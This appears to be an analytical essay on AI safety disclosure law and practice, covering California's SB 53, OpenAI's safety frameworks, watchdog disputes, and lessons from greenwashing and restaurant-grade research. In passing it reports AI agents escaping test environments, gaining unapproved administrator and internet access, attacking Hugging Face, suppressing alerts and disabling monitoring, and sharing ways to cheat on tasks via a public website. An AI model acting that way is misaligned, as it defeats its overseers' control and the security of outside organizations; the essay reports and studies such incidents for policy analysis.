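It is also weaker evidence about OpenAI's carefulness than it might seem. Suppose an incident this serious happens to 30% of careless companies and 10% of careful ones. A reader who first thought a company equally likely to be careless or careful should think it 75% likely to be careless after such an incident. But escapes may depend mostly on how capable a company's models are and how hard it tests them. In that case the shares might be closer. If they were 30% and 25%, the probability would rise only to 55%. A company with weak models, or one that never tests them for hacking, could be very careless and have no escapes to report.

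The incident does show a limit of the White House scores, because Wang and colleagues couldn't tell from a company's description whether its defenses would work. OpenAI came first in their study, and its statement about a secure research environment helped it earn points for protecting model weights. About a year and a half after the study's cutoff, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. This doesn't prove the score wrong, since the study scored published evidence from 2024 and OpenAI hasn't reported that anyone stole its weights.

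A company that publishes more also gives its critics more to use, and is easier to sue than one that keeps damaging findings to itself. The public would have heard about the attack without OpenAI, because Hugging Face disclosed it first, but many of the damaging details came from OpenAI, including the missing monitors and the signs in May. Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

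Counting published incidents would be a poor way to compare companies. If two companies each lost control of their agents 80 times, and one disclosed 27 cases while the other disclosed none, the more open company would look worse. The count also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. OpenAI reviewed old records with improved monitors, and a company that didn't look would find fewer cases.

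A fairer comparison would use the share of known incidents that each company made public. By the state's figures, OpenAI's share was at most about a third. The attorney general could calculate this only because he had the power to demand the private number. Nobody has published the same figures for Anthropic, Google or Meta.

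## Does a legal duty to disclose make disclosures more informative?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them for false statements about those risks. This should make them less likely to stay silent or lie about the risks. But each company still writes its own safety rules, and because the law holds it to them, it has a reason to keep them loose.

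### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on the most powerful models, in 2024 and then set up a working group on the subject, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) followed. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

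A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google DeepMind and xAI loosened the wording of their frameworks in 2025 without explaining why, but readers could now expect a reason for any change that counts as material.

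The company must also publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

A delay like the six weeks xAI took to publish its Grok 4 card would now be illegal for a model above the computing threshold. Companies also no longer decide for themselves which models count as "frontier" models, as OpenAI did when it said GPT-4.1 needed no card because it wasn't one. But developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so outsiders often can't tell whether the law covers a model. Legislators seem to have recognized this problem, because they told the state's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify the definitions when it recommends changes to them.

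SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Readers of a redacted report at least know that the missing evidence exists, which they wouldn't know if the company had left a test out without saying so.

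Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company in that group. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, so a watchdog group that spots a violation can complain but can't sue the company under this law.

### What the public doesn't see

Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary, but it will combine the incidents and keep the companies anonymous, so customers won't be able to use it to compare OpenAI with Google.

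The law also defines incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. The only other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophe and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure rules. Days later, Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes, which also fell outside the rules.

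The EU's regulator gets more information than the public does. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send a full framework and a detailed report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to deal with the risks. METR (2025) wrote an example framework, based mainly on the code, that includes risk tiers, safeguards and estimates of when a company's models will reach higher tiers. In 2026 OpenAI published a framework that it describes as the public summary of its EU document. It has no such estimates, though the AI Office may have them.

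New York's RAISE Act is closer to California's law. The table shows the RAISE Act's terms as Governor Kathy Hochul announced them when she signed it in December 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code and AI Act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main audience | The public | The AI Office | The public, with a new state oversight office |
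| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million. A regulator that sees the full report and can impose a fine of that size is more likely to catch and deter a false statement than a newspaper reader is. But the public has to trust that the regulator is diligent, and independent experts can't point out what it missed.

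### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. The framework covers four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except manipulation.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, then looked for the tiers in OpenAI's system cards. It found none for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

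OpenAI's promise was looser than this accusation suggests. The company wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and never expressly promised to publish a tier for each model.

The Midas Project has a better argument under the statute, which requires a large developer to summarize the results of the assessments it makes under its framework. OpenAI states in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made this estimate for GPT-6 Astra, it had to publish a summary of the result; otherwise, it needs to explain why its most powerful model was an exception to its stated practice.

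For hacking and biological weapons, OpenAI may have withheld little information by not stating the tiers, because a reader could work them out by comparing the two frameworks. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking under the older framework, and it defines Critical almost the same way as tier 3. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the GPT-5.6 models "High" for hacking and for biological and chemical risk, which corresponds to tier 2.

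By contrast, the older framework has no rating for loss of control. Its closest category covers AI that improves itself, where OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be below High. A model could fall below that level and still evade its developer's monitoring, so the missing loss-of-control tier would have given readers new information. It would also have been useful in September, two months after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test.

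The Midas Project could make this complaint without a leak or technical expertise because OpenAI had named the categories and numbered the tiers, so anyone could search a system card for them. If OpenAI had promised only to "assess serious risks holistically", outsiders could not have noticed that anything was missing.

### An earlier dispute, and no ruling on either

The argument over tiers was the Midas Project's second with OpenAI under SB 53. The first was about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February and which was its first model to reach the High level for hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

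*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model couldn't do. It conceded that it had no definitive test for this ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the original text didn't look ambiguous to him.

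OpenAI may have meant the rule that way from the start. But it published its interpretation together with the model that would otherwise have broken the rule, so readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI was clarifying the rule or making an excuse.

No court has settled either dispute. In February the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating. It opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, and in late September it served OpenAI with a subpoena and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). That week Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta*. His November lawsuit against OpenAI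 rests on laws other than SB 53. By early December he did not appear to have brought a case under SB 53, so companies still don't know whether a phrase like "where appropriate" would protect them.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says that under SB 53 companies choose their own rules and then have to follow them. This seems to favor companies that promise as little as possible. Suppose a company that promises new safety tests every three months has a 20% chance of missing a deadline during the year, and the attorney general would then have a 50% chance of winning the maximum fine of $1 million. The promise has an expected cost of $100,000 in fines. Promising to test "as appropriate" would cost nothing in fines, because nobody could show that the company broke the promise.

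The argument is sound but limited, because a $100,000 fine is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. It is too small to deter violations or to discourage a company from making clear promises. Companies probably worry more about bad publicity and about having to hand over internal documents that could help someone else sue them.

Fewer exact promises could also leave readers better informed. Suppose there are 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones. Before the law, 60 of the careful companies and 50 of the careless ones make an exact promise, because breaking it has no legal consequences. A company that makes the promise is then 55% likely to be careful. If only 30 careful companies and 5 careless ones still make it after the law, that probability rises to 86%.

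In this example the number of exact promises falls from 110 to 35, so a study that scored the frameworks for specificity would report a steep decline. Yet readers learn more than ten times as much on average, measured in bits, about which companies are careful. This result depends on careless companies dropping exact promises faster than careful ones do. If cautious lawyers at the careful companies removed the exact wording first, readers would learn less than before.

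### OpenAI's framework before and after the law

OpenAI's two safety frameworks allow a rough comparison. OpenAI published its current Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 passed, and later wrote a second framework for regulators.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
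| AI that speeds up AI research | A model generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | No number |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked risk | One of four risks, but with no tiers |
| Loss of control | No rating of its own | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |

The law clearly improved the disclosure in the first row. OpenAI took its new figures from the statute, and they cover much smaller disasters than the old ones, though the statute also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's wording doesn't mention. The changes in the last two rows would raise a completeness score, because OpenAI now addresses two subjects that it had left out or not rated. They would raise a specificity score less, because OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects to handle the risk mainly by monitoring models after release.

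The second row supports the worry about vagueness. OpenAI's most exact threshold is missing from the document it designates as its SB 53 framework. The older framework is still public, and a false statement about it could still break the law. But the duty to comply applies to the designated framework, so OpenAI could now miss that threshold with less legal risk. In February, the Midas Project had treated the older framework as binding.

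OpenAI may have wanted one document that would satisfy both California and the EU. The comparison covers only one company, and the EU code influenced the new text as much as SB 53 did. A better study would score many companies' frameworks before and after the law, for example with SaferAI's 65 criteria, and compare them with the frameworks of companies too small for the law to cover.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover ten subjects, but the company only has to describe its approach to each. On the use of outside assessors, OpenAI wrote that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which addresses the subject but lets OpenAI comply without ever consulting an expert. Defenders of the law can still point out that the list guarantees coverage. A large developer would find it harder today to defend leaving out biological weapons and loss of control, as Cohere did.

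Public pressure is a better answer. The Midas Project's complaints drew national coverage, and OpenAI had to defend its wording to reporters twice within a year. A company that replaced its tiers with something vaguer would have to publish a justification, which critics could quote. How well this works depends on whether a few small organizations keep reading the documents closely and whether companies care about the criticism. By early December, there was no sign that OpenAI had added the missing tiers.

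### Proposals to change SB 53

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom, Lehane (2025) asked California to accept compliance with federal or international rules in place of its own. The legislature granted a small part of this request by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept federal rules on incident reporting if they are at least as strict as the state's.

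A year later, on August 21, 2026, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for a tougher version. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information, which is almost exactly what happened in the Hugging Face attack. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

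Support for regulation can be a costly signal, but this proposal would have cost OpenAI less than its competitors because it had already begun to pay for such safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new rules could form a "moat" against smaller rivals but might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Both a careful company and one that mainly wanted to burden its rivals would have had reason to make the request, so it is weak evidence of which kind OpenAI is.

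The proposal would also improve safety more than disclosure. Monitoring might have stopped the attack, but in its published request OpenAI didn't ask for companies to tell the public what they find through monitoring. A wider definition of a reportable incident would have addressed that omission more directly.

The request came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, and there is no sign that such an amendment became law. In September OpenAI backed four other California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One would create a framework for independent safety assessments, and another would set standards for AI auditors. It is unclear whether they became law.

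One version of California's SB 53 would have required a yearly outside audit of whether each company followed its own safety rules, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement. Companies must describe their approach to outside assessment, but the state doesn't check whether any assessment took place unless the attorney general investigates.

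### Telling investors about risk

Anthropic's securities filings in 2026 made some of its statements about risk subject to a much older disclosure law. A company that sells shares to the American public can owe investors compensation if its offering document contains a material false statement or omits a fact whose absence makes the document misleading. Investors generally don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them.

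Investor lawsuits put far more money at stake than SB 53 does. Suppose a company raises $10 billion, and its shares then lose a tenth of their value because a claim about its safeguards turns out to be false. Investors could seek up to $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation. They can also sue without waiting for the attorney general. Their suits seek compensation for a fall in share prices, which SB 53 expressly excludes from property damage.

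A risk statement for investors has a different purpose from one in a system card. Investors want to know what could reduce the value of their shares, such as a lawsuit, a new regulation or an accident that drives customers away. Anthropic was describing danger to the public when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk in its September system card.

The threat of a lawsuit also affects warnings and reassurances differently. Leaving out a risk can be very expensive, while adding one more warning to a long list costs almost nothing. Lawyers at both careful and careless companies would therefore include a sentence about catastrophic misuse. In a system card, the same warning might put off customers, so a company has less reason to include it unless the company believes the warning is true.

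Exact reassurances, by contrast, deserve more trust in an offering document than on a launch page. Investors could sue, for example, if a company falsely told them that an outside laboratory had tested every model before release. Vague reassurances gain much less credibility from appearing in an offering document, because American courts usually dismiss phrases like "we take safety seriously" as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on.

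## How have other industries measured empty disclosure?

Companies were publishing vague assurances about pollution and business risks long before they published any about AI. Researchers have tried to identify the empty ones by measuring how vague the wording is, comparing what companies disclose with how they perform, and checking whether readers react. Even with far better data than anyone has on AI safety, they have disagreed about basic results.

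### Vague climate promises

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives*, analyzed 14,584 annual reports from about 1,500 large companies for the years 2010 to 2020. They took a general language model and trained it further on about two million paragraphs of climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. They then taught it to find climate commitments and to separate the specific ones from the vague ones. Their measure is a simple fraction:

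cheap talk index = vague climate commitments / all climate commitments

A company that makes 20 commitments, 12 of them vague, scores 0.6. A longer report doesn't score better unless the extra commitments are specific.

Bingler and colleagues found more cheap talk, not less as they had expected, from companies that publicly supported the TCFD recommendations, a voluntary standard for climate disclosure. Supporters scored 3.9 percentage points higher on the index, after adjustments for finances, country and sector. Companies that had set climate targets for outside verification scored about the same as others. Only companies that Climate Action 100+, an investor campaign, had singled out for pressure scored lower, by 3.6 points. In the version published in a finance journal, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) also concluded that only targeted engagement was associated with less cheap talk.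 Signing up to a disclosure standard was therefore a poor guide to how specific a company would be.

The link between vague wording and conduct was weaker. Over the whole period, companies with more cheap talk didn't increase their emissions any faster. But from 2017 to 2020, a company with ten points more cheap talk had growth in total emissions about three percentage points higher. Even then, the full statistical model, including country and sector, explained only about 7% of the variation in emissions growth, so the index would be nearly useless for predicting a single company's emissions growth.

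Bingler and colleagues also compared the index with news coverage of environmental scandals. Companies with more cheap talk had slightly more bad coverage the following year, but companies also made vaguer commitments in years of bad coverage. Vague promises may be partly an attempt to repair a damaged reputation.

These results adjust for a company's country and sector but not for other lasting differences between companies, which can matter a great deal. Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026), in *Measuring climate credibility?*, divided each company's emissions growth by how often its executives had used climate language in the previous year's calls with investors. Companies with a high ratio seemed to borrow a smaller share of their debt from banks. But when Chortareas and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years, the link shrank by about four-fifths and could easily have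 been chance. They avoid calling a high ratio greenwashing, since a count of climate words doesn't show whether anybody promised anything.

The software also has limits. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 works on the subject and found that language models recognize climate topics almost perfectly but still struggle to separate specific commitments from vague ones, partly because the people who label the training examples disagree. It also found that nobody has assembled a dataset of verified greenwashing. Researchers can therefore check whether a model agrees with human readers about vagueness, but not how often vague companies are misleading.

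### Do cleaner companies disclose more?

Since the late 1980s, US law has required many factories to report how much of each toxic chemical they release. Companies supply the figures themselves but can't choose to withhold them. Accounting researchers have used these figures to study whether cleaner companies say more about the environment, and two well-known studies reached opposite conclusions.

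In 2002 Dennis Patten compared the toxic releases of 131 American companies with the environmental passages in their 1990 annual reports. After allowing for size and industry, he found that companies with larger toxic releases disclosed more. In 2008 Peter Clarkson and colleagues examined 191 companies in five heavily polluting industries and found the opposite, that cleaner companies disclosed more.

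The two studies measured different things. Patten measured how much companies wrote about the environment in their annual reports, where a polluter may have to discuss cleanup costs and lawsuits, and has a reputation to defend. Clarkson and colleagues scored voluntary environmental reports and websites on a 95-point scale, with 79 points for "hard" items, such as emissions figures, and 16 for "soft" ones, such as a statement of environmental vision. Heavy polluters can write a vision statement as easily as cleaner companies can, but publishing their emissions would embarrass them.

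Both findings could be true of the same companies. Suppose a dirty refinery writes 40 lines about its love of nature and gives no figures, while a clean one writes 15 lines that include its emissions of five pollutants. Anyone who counts lines will conclude that the dirty refinery discloses more, and anyone who counts hard figures will conclude the reverse. (The samples and years also differed, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole disagreement.)

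A promise with a number and a date can be compared more directly with what a company does. *When corporate climate promises don't match the numbers*, the European Corporate Governance Institute's account of a lecture, reports that the average company was cutting emissions 5.8 percentage points more slowly than its pledge required. Fast-growing companies had some of the largest shortfalls. Companies with longer-term pledges had smaller ones, perhaps because gradual plans are more realistic, but a later deadline also means smaller cuts each year.

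### Do readers react?

A disclosure that tells readers nothing new shouldn't change what they do. In 2016 Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu applied this idea to the risk sections of American companies' annual filings. They used software to count names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the number of words.

The invented sentence "Two customers, Acme and Borealis, provided 41% of our revenue in 2015" has four such details in 12 words, so it scores 33%. "The loss of important customers could harm our business" scores zero. Hope and colleagues found that share prices reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk sections, and that financial analysts could assess those companies' risks better.

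A reaction shows that readers thought they had learned something, but they might have been wrong. A company can also raise its score with details that don't matter, such as the date and city of a safety meeting.

Reactions also depend on where readers see the information. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants cut those intentions by a further 9%. The city already had this information, so much of the effect came from showing it to people who were choosing where to eat.

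### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window, starting in January 1998. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, published in 2003, reported impressive results:

| Outcome | Effect of the grades, according to Jin and Leslie |
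|---|---|
| Inspection scores | Up 5.3% where display was compulsory and 3.9% where it was voluntary |
| Revenue where display was compulsory | Up 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, down 1% for those with a C |
| Hospital admissions for food-borne illness | Down 20% |

Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue hadn't changed when its hygiene did. Customers had evidently learned something they cared about.

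The higher scores didn't prove that kitchens were cleaner. The county had changed its scoring rules in July 1997, and Jin and Leslie estimated that the change alone added about eight points, nearly twice the 4.4 points they credited to compulsory grades. Inspectors might also have become more lenient once a bad grade could drive customers away. The fall in hospital admissions was the best evidence of a real improvement, and it became famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades.

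Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined that result. Jin and Leslie had used hospital data for 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues gathered data for 1983 to 2009, along with decades of reported illnesses, and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the grades. Contaminated eggs were the main cause. Illness was already falling by 1998, and it fell just as far in neighboring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades:

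| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with all of California, including the north, which the outbreak hadn't reached. Ho and colleagues ran the same analysis on the rest of Southern California, pretending those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found an apparent effect of about the same size. The effect in Los Angeles disappeared when they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected a flaw in the statistical model.

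Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply of the same title. Admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California, and they suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene across Southern California as well. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began in 1994. The supposed effect also appeared at full strength in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors, who visited each restaurant only once or twice a year, could have graded most of them. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation.

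Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and revenue, so it's still plausible that the grades changed what customers and restaurants did. But the grades may be less informative than they look. In *Fudging the Nudge*, a 2012 study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, Daniel Ho concluded that inspectors differed too much for New York's grades to be reliable.

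Anyone measuring the effect of California's AI law could easily repeat the original mistake. If AI agents escape from their test environments less often in 2027, the reason might be the law, or it might be the security work that followed the attack on Hugging Face. It would also be hard to find a comparison group like Orange County, because the law covers the largest American developers at once.

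### Companies that overstate their use of AI

Many companies outside the AI industry now have a reason to exaggerate how much AI they use, since investors reward it. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) sorts this "AI-washing" into types. In one type, which is close to ethics-washing, a company publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. The paper is conceptual, but others have tried to measure the gap between what companies say about AI and what they do.

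*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) cites an estimate by Li that the gap is large in about 10.8% of US company-quarters (a company-quarter is one company over three months). The figure depends on how big a gap Li counted as large.

Wen and Guo built a detector for 4,892 companies listed in China. It compares the claims in annual reports with images, videos of investor calls, and evidence that is harder to fake, such as patents, job advertisements for AI specialists and research spending. It scored 0.88 out of 1 on a standard measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

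This accuracy is partly circular. To find likely cases of AI-washing, Wen and Guo first selected companies that talked about AI a lot but invested little in it. They then gave the detector information about investment, so it could do well by learning the selection rule. But six experts also reviewed 8,000 of the cases, and the labels caught 91% of the 1,247 company-quarters in which the Chinese securities regulator had confirmed a violation. This is better evidence than most greenwashing research has, though the comparison with the regulator's findings covers only the violations it chose to pursue.

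The number of candidates also seems too high. The rule required a company to be in the top quarter of its industry for AI talk and the bottom quarter for AI investment. If talk and investment were unrelated, about 6% of cases would meet both conditions, and at most 25% could. Wen and Guo report 21,847 candidates out of 88,412, or 24.7%. Nearly every company that talked a lot about AI would have to be among those that invested least, which is hard to believe. Wen and Guo may have described the rule incompletely.

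Low investment doesn't prove that a claim is false either. An insurer that rents a model from OpenAI can use AI in most of its work without filing a patent or hiring a researcher.

### Applying these methods to AI safety

| Method | What researchers would need | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing wording with later conduct | Dated policies, examples labeled specific or vague, and a record of conduct | The policies and some labeled examples, but no consistent record of conduct |
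| Comparing disclosure with performance | A count of safety failures that every developer has to report in the same way | California receives reports of some serious incidents but keeps them confidential |
| Measuring readers' reactions | Sales, usage or share prices just before and after a disclosure | Some of the figures, but most cards come out on the same day as the model |
| Comparing talk with investment | The money, staff and computing power that each company spends on safety | Outsiders can count job advertisements and research papers, but not most of the spending |

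The first method is the easiest to start, because SaferAI's study of safety frameworks contains 780 scores and the wording behind them. Researchers could use these to train a model like the one Bingler and colleagues built. The simpler count that Hope and colleagues used would miss too much. It would fall when Google DeepMind replaced "2020–2024" with "historical rates", because the dates disappeared. But it would give zero to both G42's vague "strict, proactive measures" and Meta's much firmer "we will stop development".

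Relating the wording to conduct is much harder, because there are so few developers. Bingler and colleagues found a link between cheap talk and total emissions, but its p-value and the number of observations imply a correlation of only about 0.05. Researchers would need about 2,800 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a link that weak. With 15 AI developers and one observation of each per year, that would take almost 190 years. Researchers could get enough observations quickly by adding small developers from Hugging Face, but most of those have neither a safety framework nor a record of conduct.

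AI has no counterpart to the toxic-release figures that the second method needs. The closest is the private count of lost-control incidents that OpenAI gave California's attorney general, but that covers one company and came out through an investigation. Researchers would also have to agree on how to adjust for size. They can divide a factory's releases by its sales, but it is less clear whether to divide AI incidents by the number of tests, the hours that agents ran or the number of dangerous models. A company that tests more would look better or worse depending on the choice.

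If researchers get such figures, the dispute between Patten and Clarkson suggests that they should score hard and soft statements separately. An overall completeness score could be positively related, negatively related or unrelated to safety, depending on which kind of statement it mostly counted.

Reader reactions are more promising, at least for cards published after the model. When a system card appears on launch day, researchers can't tell whether customers are responding to the safety results or to the new model. But the cards for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the models, so researchers with daily usage figures could check whether usage changed when the cards appeared. With only a few late cards, an unrelated event in the same week could mislead them, as the salmonella outbreak did in Los Angeles.

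An experiment would avoid that problem and wouldn't require many developers. Researchers could ask several hundred business software buyers to choose between two models, and randomly vary whether a model's card reports an outside test, an in-house test or only a reassurance. If this didn't affect the buyers' choices, a developer would gain nothing from them by paying for an outside test.

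## Which disclosure designs are hardest to use for show?

Before trusting a safety result, a buyer would want to know who chose the test, who saw the outcome first and who could have stopped its publication. The answers depend on how companies and lawmakers design the disclosure. Some designs only govern how a company writes its own account, while others, such as outside audits, let someone else examine the evidence.

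### Rules for a company's own account

A company that fixes its thresholds and test plan before it sees any results can't simply report whichever test went best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors register their questions, measurements and success criteria in advance, as researchers do in many sciences.

The plan also has to cover small details. To judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Five employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that no participant thought the model had reached the threshold.

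METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes both the question and the follow-ups. An employee who put the chance at 40% had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero. The follow-ups could correct employees who had mistakenly overstated the model's ability, but not those who had understated it. METR suggested adding an answer option for a chance below 1%. A plan written in advance could also have required follow-ups with everyone.

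A company can still cheat by running the tests privately and then registering a plan it knows the model will pass. Giving the plan to an outside body before training ends would make that harder, but it wouldn't stop the company from setting a threshold too high to matter.

A common template, such as STREAM for biological tests, makes it easier to spot gaps and compare companies, but it mostly helps readers who can check the answers.

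Publishing at or before launch prevents a company from winning customers first and releasing bad results later. Anyone can check the publication date, and California now requires the largest developers to meet this deadline. But the deadline doesn't apply while a company uses a model only internally, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

Public change logs let readers see whether a company moved a threshold just before a model reached it. They also make honest corrections more useful. In September 2026 Anthropic revised its July explanation of several hacking incidents, which had relied on what Claude wrote in its reasoning. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company admitted that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain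 English* that a dated correction keeps a record of what an organization knew and why it changed its account, while a silent edit would hide both.

A company could hide an important change among trivial ones or give an empty reason for it. METR's method is harder to abuse. METR published separate reviews of Anthropic's original report and of the revision it expected, with a list of the differences, so readers could see which correction followed from METR's complaint.

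Logged redactions show readers where a company has removed something. They are more useful if an outsider reads the full text. Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of its report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR read the version that included them. An earlier METR review (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts.

A company can get around a review of its redactions by leaving evidence out of the document from the start. Anthropic's section on automated research relied heavily on an unpublished survey, internal tests and internal monitoring. It had no redactions for METR to assess, so someone who counted redactions would have concluded that Anthropic had withheld nothing from the section.

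### Reports by staff and reports of incidents

Employees can compare a company's public claims with what happens inside it. California law lets them sue an employer that retaliates against them for certain safety reports, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A similar Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 and also creates confidential channels for staff, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Any company can publish a whistleblowing policy, but it can't cancel these legal rights if a report embarrasses it.

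One OpenAI team noticed unapproved internet access weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A protected report to a regulator might have exposed that access, but only if an employee had recognized its importance. Employees who own shares in the company also have a financial reason to keep quiet, and a reporting channel that leads only to managers may help those managers keep a problem inside the company.

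Mandatory incident reporting does not depend on an employee being willing to speak. In late August 2026, two researchers searching the open web found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language site for programmers that OpenAI agents had turned into a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tasks. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that the incident dated from May and that OpenAI had known about it for weeks without disclosing it.

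A legal duty to disclose incidents would have applied to OpenAI here only if the law's definition of an incident covered this one. California's law counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. Requiring each company to state how much of its agents' activity it monitors would also help readers judge whether a company that reports no incidents had none or didn't check for them.

### How much an auditor can establish

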